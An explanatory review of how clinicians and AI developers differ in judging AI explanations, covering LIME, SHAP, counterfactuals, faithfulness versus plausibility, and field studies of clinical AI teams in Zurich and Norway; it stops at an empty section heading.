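# How domain experts and developers differ in judging whether AI explanations are useful

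## What AI explanations are and who reads them

An AI explanation is information given with an AI system's output to show why the system produced it or whether to believe it. Most current systems learn from data and store what they have learned as large sets of numbers, which even their makers cannot read directly. Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for explaining such systems. Both developers and domain experts use these explanations. Developers, such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers, build, train or maintain the system. Domain experts are skilled in the field where the system is used, such as medicine or fraud detection, and need not know how it works inside. They are often also the end users, who act on the output in their daily work. Most of the evidence on how the two groups differ comes from medicine, and much of it concerns clinical decision support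 systems, which are software that gives clinicians predictions or advice about a patient.

*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that the UK medicines regulator held with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. The data scientists had trained a neural network (layers of simple connected units that learn from examples) to sort synthetic patients into high and low risk of a heart attack. For one patient, it predicted high risk with 97% confidence. A bar chart beside the prediction showed the inputs behind it, including age over 75 and a history of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), kidney disease and stroke. The length of each bar showed how strongly that input counted, and its direction showed whether the input raised or lowered the predicted risk. The data scientists found the charts simple, but the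 clinicians did not, because working out how the bars combined into one patient's risk would take too long in a busy clinic. The prediction for this patient was wrong, even though every input on the chart was a sensible clinical reason for concern.

This finding is more an illustration than a measurement, because it comes from a group discussion, the data scientists were judging their own team's charts, and the clinicians had already been given a short tutorial on the methods. Few studies offer better evidence on this point, because few show the same explanation to practising clinicians and working developers and compare their answers.

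### Scores for each input

The bars in that chart were a feature attribution, an explanation that scores each input by how much it moved the prediction. They came from LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced as a way to explain any model without using its internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs. Copies closer to the original count more in the fit, and the weights in the formula become the bars. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f, π weights the copies by their closeness to the original, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The formula holds only for cases close to the original. Because the copies are random, two runs can give different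 bars, which is why Alattal and colleagues ran LIME 20 times for each patient.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the other well-known method, SHAP. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. SHAP starts from a base prediction, adds the inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. When inputs interact, these changes depend on the order in which the inputs are added, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

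In an invented example, a hospital model uses a severity grade and a white-cell count, which often rises with infection, to estimate the risk that a patient will deteriorate. The estimated risk is 0.20 when neither input is high, 0.50 when only the grade is high, 0.30 when only the count is high, and 0.80 when both are high.

| Order of adding the inputs | Step for the grade | Step for the count |
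|---|---|---|
| Grade first, then count | 0.20 to 0.50: +0.30 | 0.50 to 0.80: +0.30 |
| Count first, then grade | 0.30 to 0.80: +0.50 | 0.20 to 0.30: +0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

So the grade receives 0.40 and the count 0.20, which add up to the whole rise of 0.60. With n inputs, the score of input i is Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)], where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs and v(S) is the prediction from the inputs in S alone. With two inputs, the factorial weights are both one half, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores of this kind that always sum to the prediction and meet two further conditions of consistency.

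None of this shows that lowering the patient's white-cell count would reduce their risk. The model has learned that patients with raised counts tend to do worse, but the harm may come from an infection that also raises the count. If so, a drug that lowered the count without treating the infection would improve the score without helping the patient. Even the model's output would not fall by 0.20 if the count were normal. With the grade still high, it would drop from 0.80 to 0.50, a fall of 0.30. The 0.20 is smaller because it is an average that includes the effect of changing the count when the grade is low, even though this patient's grade is high.

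Versions of SHAP also differ in how they leave an input out. The interventional version replaces the input's value and keeps the others as they were. The conditional version lets each known input shift the expected values of the rest, so an input that the model ignores can still get a score if it is correlated with one the model uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compared the two on a bank's model of loan default by resetting up to ten top-ranked inputs to their averages. Resetting the inputs ranked highest by the interventional version cut the predicted risk of default far more, which makes that version the better guide to what the model does. Other researchers object that it tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that at least four different quantities are called Shapley values for model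 explanation, so two charts with the same label can mean different things. It recommends that authors always name the quantity they computed.

### Counterfactuals, heat maps and text

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year but would have received it on £45,000. For the invented patient, a counterfactual would be that the risk score would have been 0.50 with a normal white-cell count and the same grade. The usual method searches for the smallest change that gives the desired output, and readers don't need to know how the model works internally. But Wachter and colleagues point out that such a statement describes how the output depends on the inputs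 and requires no knowledge of cause and effect, so the warning about treating the white-cell count also applies here.

The smallest change that would alter a model's output may also be impossible. In a test on law students' records, the first search by Wachter and colleagues returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. In the UK workshops, one counterfactual for a high-risk patient removed the patient's angina and diabetes and lowered the patient's age.

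For images, the scores apply to regions of the picture, and a heat map shows them as colours laid over it. The map depends a good deal on the method used to produce it. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, applied two heat-map methods to the same lesion-detecting network, using synthetic mammograms. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network in turn and records the effect, matched the true position of the lesions much better than Eigen CAM, which extracts the dominant patterns in the network's internal activity. The maps also shifted when the researchers rotated an image or lowered the simulated radiation dose, even where the network's accuracy held steady. A radiologist who dismisses a heat map may therefore be reacting to the explanation method rather than the network.

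Written explanations give the reasons for a model's output in sentences. In one common design, a second component is trained on explanations written by people to produce similar text for the model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, observe that this training rewards text that convinces people but does not ensure that the text matches the model's computation.

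All the examples so far explain one case and are usually called local explanations. A global explanation covers the whole model, for instance by ranking the inputs by their importance across all patients. Alattal and colleagues ranked inputs this way for three models trained on the same records. Previous angina came first for the logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and the neural network, while age came first for the random forest, which combines many decision trees. Living in the North East was fifth for the logistic regression but was not in the top five for the other two. These rankings describe the models, and only indirectly the causes of heart attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a compromise between local and global explanations, in which the reader sees a small set of cases picked to cover the inputs that matter most.

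### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computed. Plausibility is how well the explanation fits what a knowledgeable person believes about the case. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that doing so is dangerous when someone acts on the explanation.

For the invented patient with a score of 0.80, the chart that gives 0.40 to the grade and 0.20 to the count is faithful. But if the doctor knows that this patient takes steroids, which can raise the white-cell count without any infection, the bar for the count looks wrong to her. It is wrong about the patient but right about the model, which did raise the score because of the count. A chart that gave the full 0.60 to the grade and nothing to the count would match the doctor's own view of the case, so she would find it plausible. It would also be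 unfaithful, since a normal count would have lowered the output to 0.50, and she would not learn from it the fact she most needs, that part of the score rests on a side effect of the steroids. An engineer checking the model would prefer the first chart.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When the classifier labelled one husky a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. This explanation was faithful because the classifier had relied on the snow, but implausible because no zoologist would accept snow as a reason to call an animal a wolf.

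Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Researchers instead test faithfulness on the model itself. One test removes the input with the highest score and checks that the output changes more than when other inputs are removed. Another scrambles the network's learned settings. If the heat map stays the same, it cannot have reflected what the network had learned. Neither test gives a simple pass or fail, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

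The two properties can also go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that language models whose written explanations scored higher on plausibility also tended to score higher on faithfulness. But the sample was small, and another language model, GPT-4o, judged plausibility, so the result is weak evidence of what a doctor would find plausible.

### Three meanings of "useful"

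When people call an explanation useful, they may mean that they find it helpful. This is perceived usefulness, which a questionnaire can measure. They may also mean that it helps people understand the model better, which a researcher can test by asking people to predict the model's output on new cases or to find a flaw in it. In the wolf experiment, 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning saw the classifier's outputs first without explanations and then with them. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. A third meaning is that the explanation helps people make better decisions. To test this, Lago and colleagues suggest having medical professionals do the same task with and without the explanation and comparing their accuracy or speed.

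An explanation that succeeds in one sense may fail in another. A doctor could like the bar chart, learn from it to predict the model's scores, and still follow the model when it is wrong, which researchers call over-reliance. Better decisions also do not prove that the explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer.

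Developers and domain experts also want different results. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of an engineer who concludes from an explanation that she knows how to fix the model, and a doctor who concludes that he can trust it for diagnosing cancer. The doctor's trust is a weak measure of success, since it can rise for a bad model as easily as for a good one. The engineer's conclusion is also less secure than it seems, because the same work reported no successful use of explanations for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier offered some evidence that explanations can help with debugging. Crowd workers who read LIME explanations marked words that a text classifier should ignore, and about 11 minutes of this work produced a classifier that did better on new web pages. But the researchers knew the flaw in advance and had chosen the data because of it.

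### From physicians' requests to engineers' tools

Physicians wanted explanations from medical programs even when the programs ran on hand-written rules. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) had 146 physicians rate 15 possible demands on such programs from −2 to +2. The ability to explain advice came first, at 1.42, while never making a wrong diagnosis scored −0.45. Another 29 respondents, non-physicians who worked in medical research or medical computing, rated explanation higher, at 1.78. More than half of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing, so the group was probably keener on computers than most physicians. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that programs adapt their explanations to the user's needs and background.

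The later methods for explaining learned models came mostly from machine-learning researchers, who tested them on people who were easy to recruit. The LIME paper opens with a picture of a doctor reading an explanation of a flu prediction, but its experiments used crowd workers and students. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee asked groups of 30 and 52 crowd workers to divide credit in two short puzzles. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that researchers were building explanations for themselves. In their quick scan of a workshop reading list, four of the 14 relevant papers with a method to test used data from studies of human behaviour.

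Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and could confirm that 128 of them, or 0.7%, tested their explanations with people. Their search relied on words in titles and abstracts and must have missed some tests, but even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. Many of the tests involved college students or only two or three domain experts, and researchers often asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable.

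Use in industry followed the same pattern. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations and found that Shapley values were the most common kind of feature score. The most common readers of explanations were machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug models, followed by domain experts such as loan officers. Yet the organisations generally used domain experts' judgement as the standard for a correct explanation, and some had experts check explanations before any user saw them.

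## Theoretical reasons to expect different judgements

An explanation is useful to a person only if it can change what that person does. A doctor who would give the same treatment whatever the explanation showed gains nothing from it, however clear it is. Developers and doctors make different decisions, so they have reason to value the same explanation differently even when both understand it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give this idea a mathematical form. They describe a decision by the actions open to a person, the possible states of the world, and a score for each action in each state. The value of some information V is R(V) − R(∅), where R(V) is the average score of someone who always picks the best action given V, and R(∅) is the best average score possible without it. In their medical example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy,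 which scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not performing it scores a fixed ε between 0 and 1, so she should do the biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above ε. If ε is 0.5, an explanation that moves her estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 has no value, because she would have done the biopsy anyway. An explanation that correctly moves it from 0.6 to 0.4 has value because it changes her decision. Guo and colleagues apply the same formula to checking a model, where the reader must decide whether the training data included toxic comments.

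### One chart, two decisions

Suppose a chart explaining a model's prediction has a 10% chance of exposing a faulty input, and the fault causes 2 errors per 100 patients. A developer who finds the fault can repair the model for the next 1,000 patients, while a clinician who finds it can disregard the prediction for her current patient.

| | Developer | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Patients whose care the reader can change | 1,000 | 1 |
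| Errors the fault would cause among them | 20 | 0.02 |
| Chance that the chart exposes the fault | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Errors averted per look, on average | 2 | 0.002 |

The clinician would have to read 500 charts to avert one error. At a minute per chart, that would take more than eight hours away from patients. The developer averts two errors by looking once. The developer can therefore be right to call the chart useful even though the clinician is also right to call it useless.

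The difference comes entirely from the number of patients each reader can help, so it shrinks if the clinician can do more. If she reports the fault and the developer repairs it, her reading of the explanation also averts 2 errors on average. If nobody repairs it but she allows for it with her next 100 patients, her reading averts 0.2 errors on average.

Some information is worth more to the clinician than to the developer. If she is about to order a scan and learns that the patient had one yesterday, she may cancel the order, or read the result before she decides anything. For the developer, yesterday's scan is one entry in one record among thousands, and he can learn very little from it about whether the model works. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) describes a real case of this kind, a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians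 did not care what had caused the sepsis, since the treatment would be the same. They did want to know which data the model used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

The value of an explanation also depends on what the reader would have missed without it. Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational reader who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them, because it contains no new information. Real readers can gain because they do not extract all the information from the inputs themselves. A bar showing that age raises the risk of a heart attack contains nothing new for a cardiologist, but it may reassure an engineer that the model has learned something sensible.

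Guo and colleagues found some support for this when they reanalysed two earlier experiments. People were not very good at spotting deceptive hotel reviews alone, and highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. People who judged whether product reviews were positive gained almost nothing from any explanation, because their own judgements already contained most of the information the explanations could add. But highlighting random words also raised accuracy on the hotel reviews, by 7 points, so much of the benefit may have had little to do with which words were highlighted.

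### Explanations built for their makers

If developers and clinicians need different things, it matters who designs the explanation. Miller and colleagues claimed that AI researchers build explanations for themselves. They based this on Alan Cooper's earlier argument that programmers in charge of design produce software that suits programmers, and they expected the same failure wherever the people who understand a model best decide what counts as a good explanation of it. In their scan of a workshop reading list, only one of the 17 relevant papers built its method on social-science research into explanation. This is weak evidence for their claim, because the list was short and a researcher who ignores psychology might produce charts that nobody finds useful, including developers.

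Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, make the milder claim, which seems easier to defend, that many explanation methods do not specify who they are for and so end up clearest to the people who build them. This can happen even when developers care about their users. In interviews for *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), developers said that clinicians in a hurry need short summaries, that complex cases call for more detail, and that patients need wording they can follow. But developers who care about clinicians can still misjudge what they need. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team whose clinicians did not need the detailed account of the model's inner workings that developers often assume users want.

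In *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021) asked people which explanations they preferred for targeted advertisements and loan decisions. Counterfactuals, which many researchers favour, were generally less popular than rankings of the inputs that had led to the decision, except after bad news such as a refused loan.

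Both theories fit this result. Researchers may have settled on a format for their own reasons. An applicant who has just been refused can also act on an explanation of what would have changed the decision, while a successful applicant has nothing to change. Ramon and colleagues predicted the exception for a different reason, that people prefer to think about positive outcomes, and after a refusal the counterfactual describes one. Their study cannot distinguish between these accounts. Its participants were consumers, so it is only indirect evidence about doctors.

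### Sorting readers by role or by knowledge

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts people by their role in relation to an AI system. Creators build the system, operators feed it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions with those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people the decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose records trained the model, and examiners audit the system. Creators want to improve the system, so on this scheme they should value reasons for individual outputs as well as details of the model's workings and training data. Executors want to make good decisions, so they should value reasons for outputs but care little about details of the model's workings unless they also operate the system. A doctor who enters the patient's data herself is both operator and executor, so she may need to know enough about the workings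 to ask the system sensible questions.

Tomsett and colleagues arrived at the roles by discussing scenarios and drawing on earlier literature, without testing what people in each role find useful. The roles also overlap. In the paper's medical scenario, doctors who help build the system count as creators, and the team debated whether the executor was the doctor who recommends a treatment or the patient who accepts it.

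Suresh and colleagues object that such schemes conflate what people know with what they want. Their framework, which they checked against 58 papers, describes the two separately. A person's knowledge may be formal (theory), instrumental (skill with tools) or personal (experience), and it may concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data, or the social setting. The person's aims may include debugging the model, complying with regulations, acting on an output, justifying that action to someone else or contesting a decision. Any kind of knowledge can go with any aim. On this view, an explanation should be useful when it serves the reader's current aim and relies on knowledge the reader has.

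This changes the calculation for the faulty input. A developer without medical training may not see that a bar on the chart makes no clinical sense, while a clinician may see it at once. Suppose the developer would notice the fault only 1% of the times he reads the chart, and the clinician 10%. Each reading by the developer averts 0.2 errors on average. Each reading by the clinician averts 0.002 if she tells nobody, but 2 if she reports the fault and the developer repairs it. The clinician is therefore the better person to read the chart if she reports faults and they are repaired, although reading it has almost no expected benefit for her own patient.

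Clinicians sometimes do this kind of work. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, of which 50 used explanations to support decisions and 24 used them to assess whether the system was good enough. In one study, health experts audited a model and could remove parts that calculated risk wrongly. Knowing that someone is a doctor is therefore only a rough guide to what she wants from an explanation.

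### Explainable to whom?

In software engineering, *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* (Köhl, Baum and colleagues, 2019) treats explainability as a quality that a system should have, like security or speed, and defines it relative to a target group G and a context C. A system is explainable to G in C, with respect to an aspect of some matter, if there is a means of producing an explanation that makes any representative member of G understand that aspect in C. A representative member has the knowledge and abilities typical of the group, so a map can still serve as an explanation for drivers even if one of them cannot read maps.

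Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, illustrate a closely related definition with a car's navigation system whose route leaves the motorway and rejoins it at the next junction, because the system has received a message about an accident on the stretch in between. The message log contains this information, but it is an explanation only for an engineer, because an ordinary driver cannot read it. For the driver, a symbol on the map at the site of the accident may be enough.

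Calling a system "explainable" is therefore incomplete without saying to whom. The data scientists and clinicians in the UK workshops could disagree about the bar charts without either group being mistaken. The same clinicians might understand the charts if they had a free hour, so the definition also needs to include the context. Neither group's judgement shows whether the charts work for the other, and charts that clinicians reject may still help with debugging.

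Later definitions of explainability still include an addressee. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers and held workshops with philosophers, psychologists and engineers. They criticised earlier work for leaving unclear what needs explaining, but still defined explainability relative to an addressee and a context. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared the competing definitions and proposed one in which an explanation need only contribute to understanding, but must have a stated goal. Requiring a goal brings the definition closer to the argument about decisions, since a person can understand a chart and still have no use for it.

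Nyrup and Robinson hold that a system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the audience's purpose requires. They apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will recover consciousness. Its makers called the model interpretable because it was a weighted sum of nine inputs familiar to neuroscientists. Nyrup and Robinson agree that this makes the model explainable to researchers who want to compare it with other studies. But they treat a physician's decision to deploy the model and her reasoning about a particular patient as separate purposes, each with its own requirements.

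One objection is that almost anything can then count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson imagine relatives who believe in astrology and ask why a patient will not wake from a coma. If the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story, an explanation based on the positions of the stars would count as good. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that the purpose is wrong because relatives are owed the truth. The reply is reasonable, but it means that a definition cannot settle whether an explanation is good enough, since somebody has to choose the purpose and defend that choice.

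### Preferences and points of agreement

The argument about decisions does not imply that experts know which explanations help them. To judge the chart in the worked example, the clinician would need to know how often it exposes a fault and how many errors the fault causes, and she is unlikely to know either. People are also easily satisfied by explanations. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) cites the psychologist Ellen Langer's 1978 finding that people accept "placebic" information, which has the grammatical form of an explanation but explains nothing. Miller and colleagues cite experiments in which people favoured simple explanations over ones that were more likely to be true.

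*Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes a program that played the video game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river, and a second program that gave reasons for the first one's moves. One version of the second program used only the part of the screen that the player program took into account. Another used the whole screen, so it could cite things that had played no part in the move. Participants tended to prefer the more detailed reasons, which the whole-screen version was designed to give. They were not domain experts, but nothing in the theory suggests that medical expertise would keep a doctor from making the same mistake of preferring a more detailed explanation even though it may cite things that played no part in the decision.

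Bohlender and Köhl therefore require that readers understand, not just feel that they do. They suggest checking whether an engineer can find and fix a bug after reading the explanation, but warn that an engineer who is given the fix could pass without understanding anything. Guo and colleagues instead measure the difference between people's average scores with and without the explanation, which can be negative.

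Some uses of explanations fit the argument less well. A patient may want to know the reason for a decision that nobody can change, and a doctor may still owe her an answer. If the doctor's reply also counts as a decision, then so could every other effect of an explanation, and the argument would no longer rule anything out. It has force only when someone names the decision and what would count as a good outcome before testing the explanation.

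Under this argument, developers and domain experts can still agree about some explanations. Suresh and colleagues point out that knowing a model's weaknesses helps people both to improve it and to decide how far to follow it. In the worked example, suppose the chart had a 50% chance of exposing a fault that caused 40 errors per 100 patients. One look would then prevent, on average, 200 errors for the developer and 0.2 for the clinician. The developer's benefit would still be a thousand times the clinician's, but the chart would now be worth a minute of either person's time. They should disagree only when the benefit is worth the time to one of them and not to the other.

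## Field studies of teams building clinical AI

Two research groups have each spent more than a year with a team building AI for a hospital. In both projects, the clinicians made little use of the explanations the developers had expected them to want. The studies are small, but they concern real systems and people who would have had to work with them, so they provide some evidence of what clinicians looked for instead.

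### A warning system in Zurich

Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, studied a design project in the neurological intensive care unit of University Hospital Zurich from October 2020 to December 2021. Clinicians and developers were designing a system for patients with bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. Days after the bleeding, these patients may develop delayed cerebral ischemia, in which part of the brain gets too little blood. This can cause lasting damage. To help doctors catch it early, the system estimates the risk that it will begin within the next 48 hours.

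The system averages the risks from two models to produce the estimate. The static model uses what doctors know at admission, such as the patient's age, any history of diabetes, and several standard scores for the severity of the bleeding. The dynamic model uses laboratory results that change during the stay, such as white blood cells, creatinine (a waste product that shows how well the kidneys work), and the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. For the patient in the prototype, the static risk was 0.91 and the dynamic risk was 0.72, so the combined risk was about 0.8.

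The developers explained both parts with Shapley values, the averaged scores behind SHAP. A bar chart showed how much each fact from admission raised or lowered the risk. A heat map showed each laboratory value as a row over time, colored pink where the value raised the risk and blue where it lowered it. A graph above it traced the total risk over the patient's stay. Clinicians could zoom in on any period, read off exact numbers and add the raw measurements.

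At the start of the project, 95 clinicians watched a video about the planned system, then rated their intention to use it at an average of 6.37 out of 7 in a questionnaire. In a focus group, an attending physician said that doctors would have to decide within minutes whether a high score made sense and whether to order an emergency scan, because these patients can get worse quickly. The researchers also held 11 interviews, and in seven of them a clinician thought aloud while looking at the prototype.

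### Three contrasts between the groups

The developers had added the Shapley values to help clinicians understand what the model was doing, but the clinicians wanted to know whether the result was plausible for the patient in front of them. One attending physician looked at the heat map of laboratory values and said that all this was unnecessary: "I am not a mathematician." The same physician pointed to a day in November when the graph showed a high risk and wanted to know what the team had done that day, whether the patient had had a scan, and whether the ischemia had occurred.

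The interview does not clearly support Bienefeld and colleagues' conclusion that Shapley values were unhelpful to clinicians. The physician said that the bar chart of admission scores made sense, then moments later dismissed the heat map of laboratory values. Both displays showed Shapley values. They differed in format (bars or colours), in time span (one moment or the whole stay) and in how well doctors knew the inputs, and any of these could explain the different reactions. The study did not show the admission scores as a heat map or the laboratory values as bars, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

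A resident physician's comments suggest that familiarity mattered a good deal. The resident accepted two of the admission scores because research had firmly linked them to ischemia. But when the display turned pink for a high white-cell count, the resident knew of no such link and wondered whether the correlation was random.

The groups also disagreed about what to trust. Developers relied on the data, and one said that the model had chosen the most relevant factors. Clinicians called its predictions "only one piece of the puzzle". An attending physician pointed out that the system could not examine the patient, so it would miss that he had stopped moving an arm, which may be an important sign. A resident suggested a way for clinicians to enter such findings so that the system could combine them with its other data. This was a request for better inputs more than for a better explanation,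 so redesigning the heat map would not have met it.

Finally, the developers saw finding unknown patterns as the point of machine learning, whereas clinicians said they would trust the system only if it rested on clinical studies. Not all the clinicians held firmly to this. One attending physician found it hard to trust a model that kept highlighting creatinine, which had no supporting evidence in the literature, but added that if the machine were right, they would have discovered a new marker and could learn a great deal.

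Plausibility is an awkward test for a warning system because the system adds most when it detects something a doctor would have missed, and its reasons are then likely to look strange. If every reason behind a high score is familiar, an experienced doctor might have reached the same conclusion without the system. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a hospital's early warning system for sepsis, whose alerts had to be delayed until symptoms appeared because clinicians did not trust them before then. The delay made the alerts more believable but reduced the advance warning they were meant to provide.

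### Why "what if" questions can mislead

The physician who rejected the heat map also asked whether the risk would go down after a dose of mannitol, a drug that lowers pressure inside the skull. Someone who has to choose a treatment would naturally ask this. A counterfactual display, which lets the user change an input and see the new score, could seem to answer it.

Bienefeld and colleagues warn against inferring causes from their model's score, because the model had learned only which inputs go together with ischemia. Creatinine raises the same problem as the invented patient's white-cell count. A clinician who saw the score fall with a lower creatinine value would be wrong to conclude that treating the kidneys would protect the brain.

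With mannitol, the error could even reverse the answer. The drug raises the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood, which is one of the dynamic model's inputs. Suppose doctors give it mostly to patients with severe brain swelling, and ischemia then occurs as in this invented table.

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe swelling | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
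| Mild swelling | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All patients | 34 of 100 (34%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

The drug lowers the risk in both groups. But a model that has the blood concentration and no measure of swelling learns only the bottom row, where the risk is 34% at a high concentration and 22% at a normal one. A physician who entered the higher concentration to check the drug's effect would see the predicted risk rise, and might withhold a treatment that works.

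Bienefeld and colleagues recommend causal models, which are designed to estimate the effects of actions. In the example, such a model would have to account for the swelling, which affects both who gets the drug and who develops ischemia. Until a system has such a model, its designers have good reason to refuse the request, however useful clinicians think the feature would be.

### Four developers and a modest model

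Bienefeld and colleagues describe their study as involving 112 developers and clinicians. That number is the sum of the 95 clinicians who answered the questionnaire, the six people in the focus group and the 11 interviews. It probably counts some people more than once. The 88.79% response rate implies that the researchers invited 107 clinicians, and even if all of them and every developer had taken part, the total would have been 111.

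The paper lists only four developers: a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers. Three developers joined the focus group, and at most four of the interviews were with developers. The claims about how developers think are therefore based on a few colleagues working on one product. Only clinicians did the think-aloud test, so nobody recorded how a developer reads the same heat map. A developer from another project might have found it just as tiring.

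The clinicians' doubts may also have been justified. The combined model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.747, which means that when comparing a randomly chosen patient who has the event with one who does not, it gives the wrong patient the higher score about a quarter of the time. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

The developers had data on 143 patients and about 60 candidate inputs, and the training procedure selected the most important inputs for each model. With so few patients, a laboratory value can look predictive by chance. The researchers tested the models on patients held out from training, which keeps chance correlations from inflating the AUC but does not show that the same values would be selected at another hospital. The resident who suspected a random correlation therefore had a sound statistical objection. There is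 also no evidence that the more familiar static model was better. Its AUC was 0.679, compared with 0.729 for the dynamic model, although the margins of error are wide enough for the difference to be chance.

A later study with more developers, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote's *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care* (2024), surveyed 19 data scientists in several rounds and interviewed 61 intensive-care clinicians about six tasks, such as monitoring patients and prescribing treatment. The two groups largely agreed on how much of each task to hand over to AI, with diagnosis the main exception. Nine of the data scientists opposed using AI for diagnosis, some because of bias and some because they expected it to undermine doctors' sense of their profession. All the clinicians were in favour as long as they kept the final decision. None mentioned a threat to their own standing, though they may have been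 reluctant to admit such a worry to an interviewer.

The clinicians did worry about standardised treatment. A nurse observed that one patient feels fine with a blood pressure at which another collapses. This fits the Zurich contrast between data and patient, and it comes from a much larger group. But the data scientists chose from fixed options while the clinicians talked freely for an hour or more, and neither group saw an explanation. The findings are therefore better evidence of the two groups' concerns than of how they would judge a heat map.

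### Predicting cerebral palsy from video

The Norwegian team that Sporsem and colleagues followed was building an application to predict cerebral palsy, a lifelong disorder of movement caused by injury to the developing brain. Doctors usually diagnose it when a child is between one and two years old, but specialists can estimate the risk at about three months by watching an infant move while lying on its back. Healthy infants of that age make small, varied movements called fidgety movements, and the absence of these movements is a warning sign. Few clinicians are trained to judge this, so some families travel long distances for an examination.

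*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy* (Groos, Adde and colleagues, 2022) describes the model behind the application. A tracker first finds 19 points on the infant's body in each frame of a video, producing a moving stick figure. The model then divides the video into five-second windows, and 70 neural networks estimate the risk of cerebral palsy from each one. The median, or middle, estimate becomes the window's score, and the median of the window scores becomes the score for the whole video. In a test on 139 infants, the model detected 15 of the 21 who developed cerebral palsy and wrongly flagged 7 of the other 118. Trained observers did about as well on the same infants.

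Researchers on the project first tried to explain the model with established methods. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Methods in Deep Learning Models for Early Detection*, Pellano, Strümke and colleagues (2024) tested two kinds of heat map that colour each body point by its importance to the prediction. They tested faithfulness in the usual way, by disturbing the highest-ranked inputs and then the others. To do this, they shifted body points by 1% of the infant's height. They also checked whether such small shifts changed the heat map. Both methods did significantly better than random colouring, and their heat maps changed little under the small shifts.

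This was a success by a developer's standards, but no clinicians took part in the test. Sporsem and colleagues report that the project's technical methods did not give clinicians satisfactory explanations, because the clinicians did not know enough about AI to understand them. After years of work on explaining the model, the team decided to build an application around it and find out what its users needed.

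The team consisted of a software developer, a data scientist, two explainable AI researchers, and a product owner. The product owner was a clinician who had collected the training videos over 17 years and ran the start-up that hoped to sell the application. Although the team included a clinician, it guessed wrongly about what other clinicians would want.

### A graph in place of an explanation

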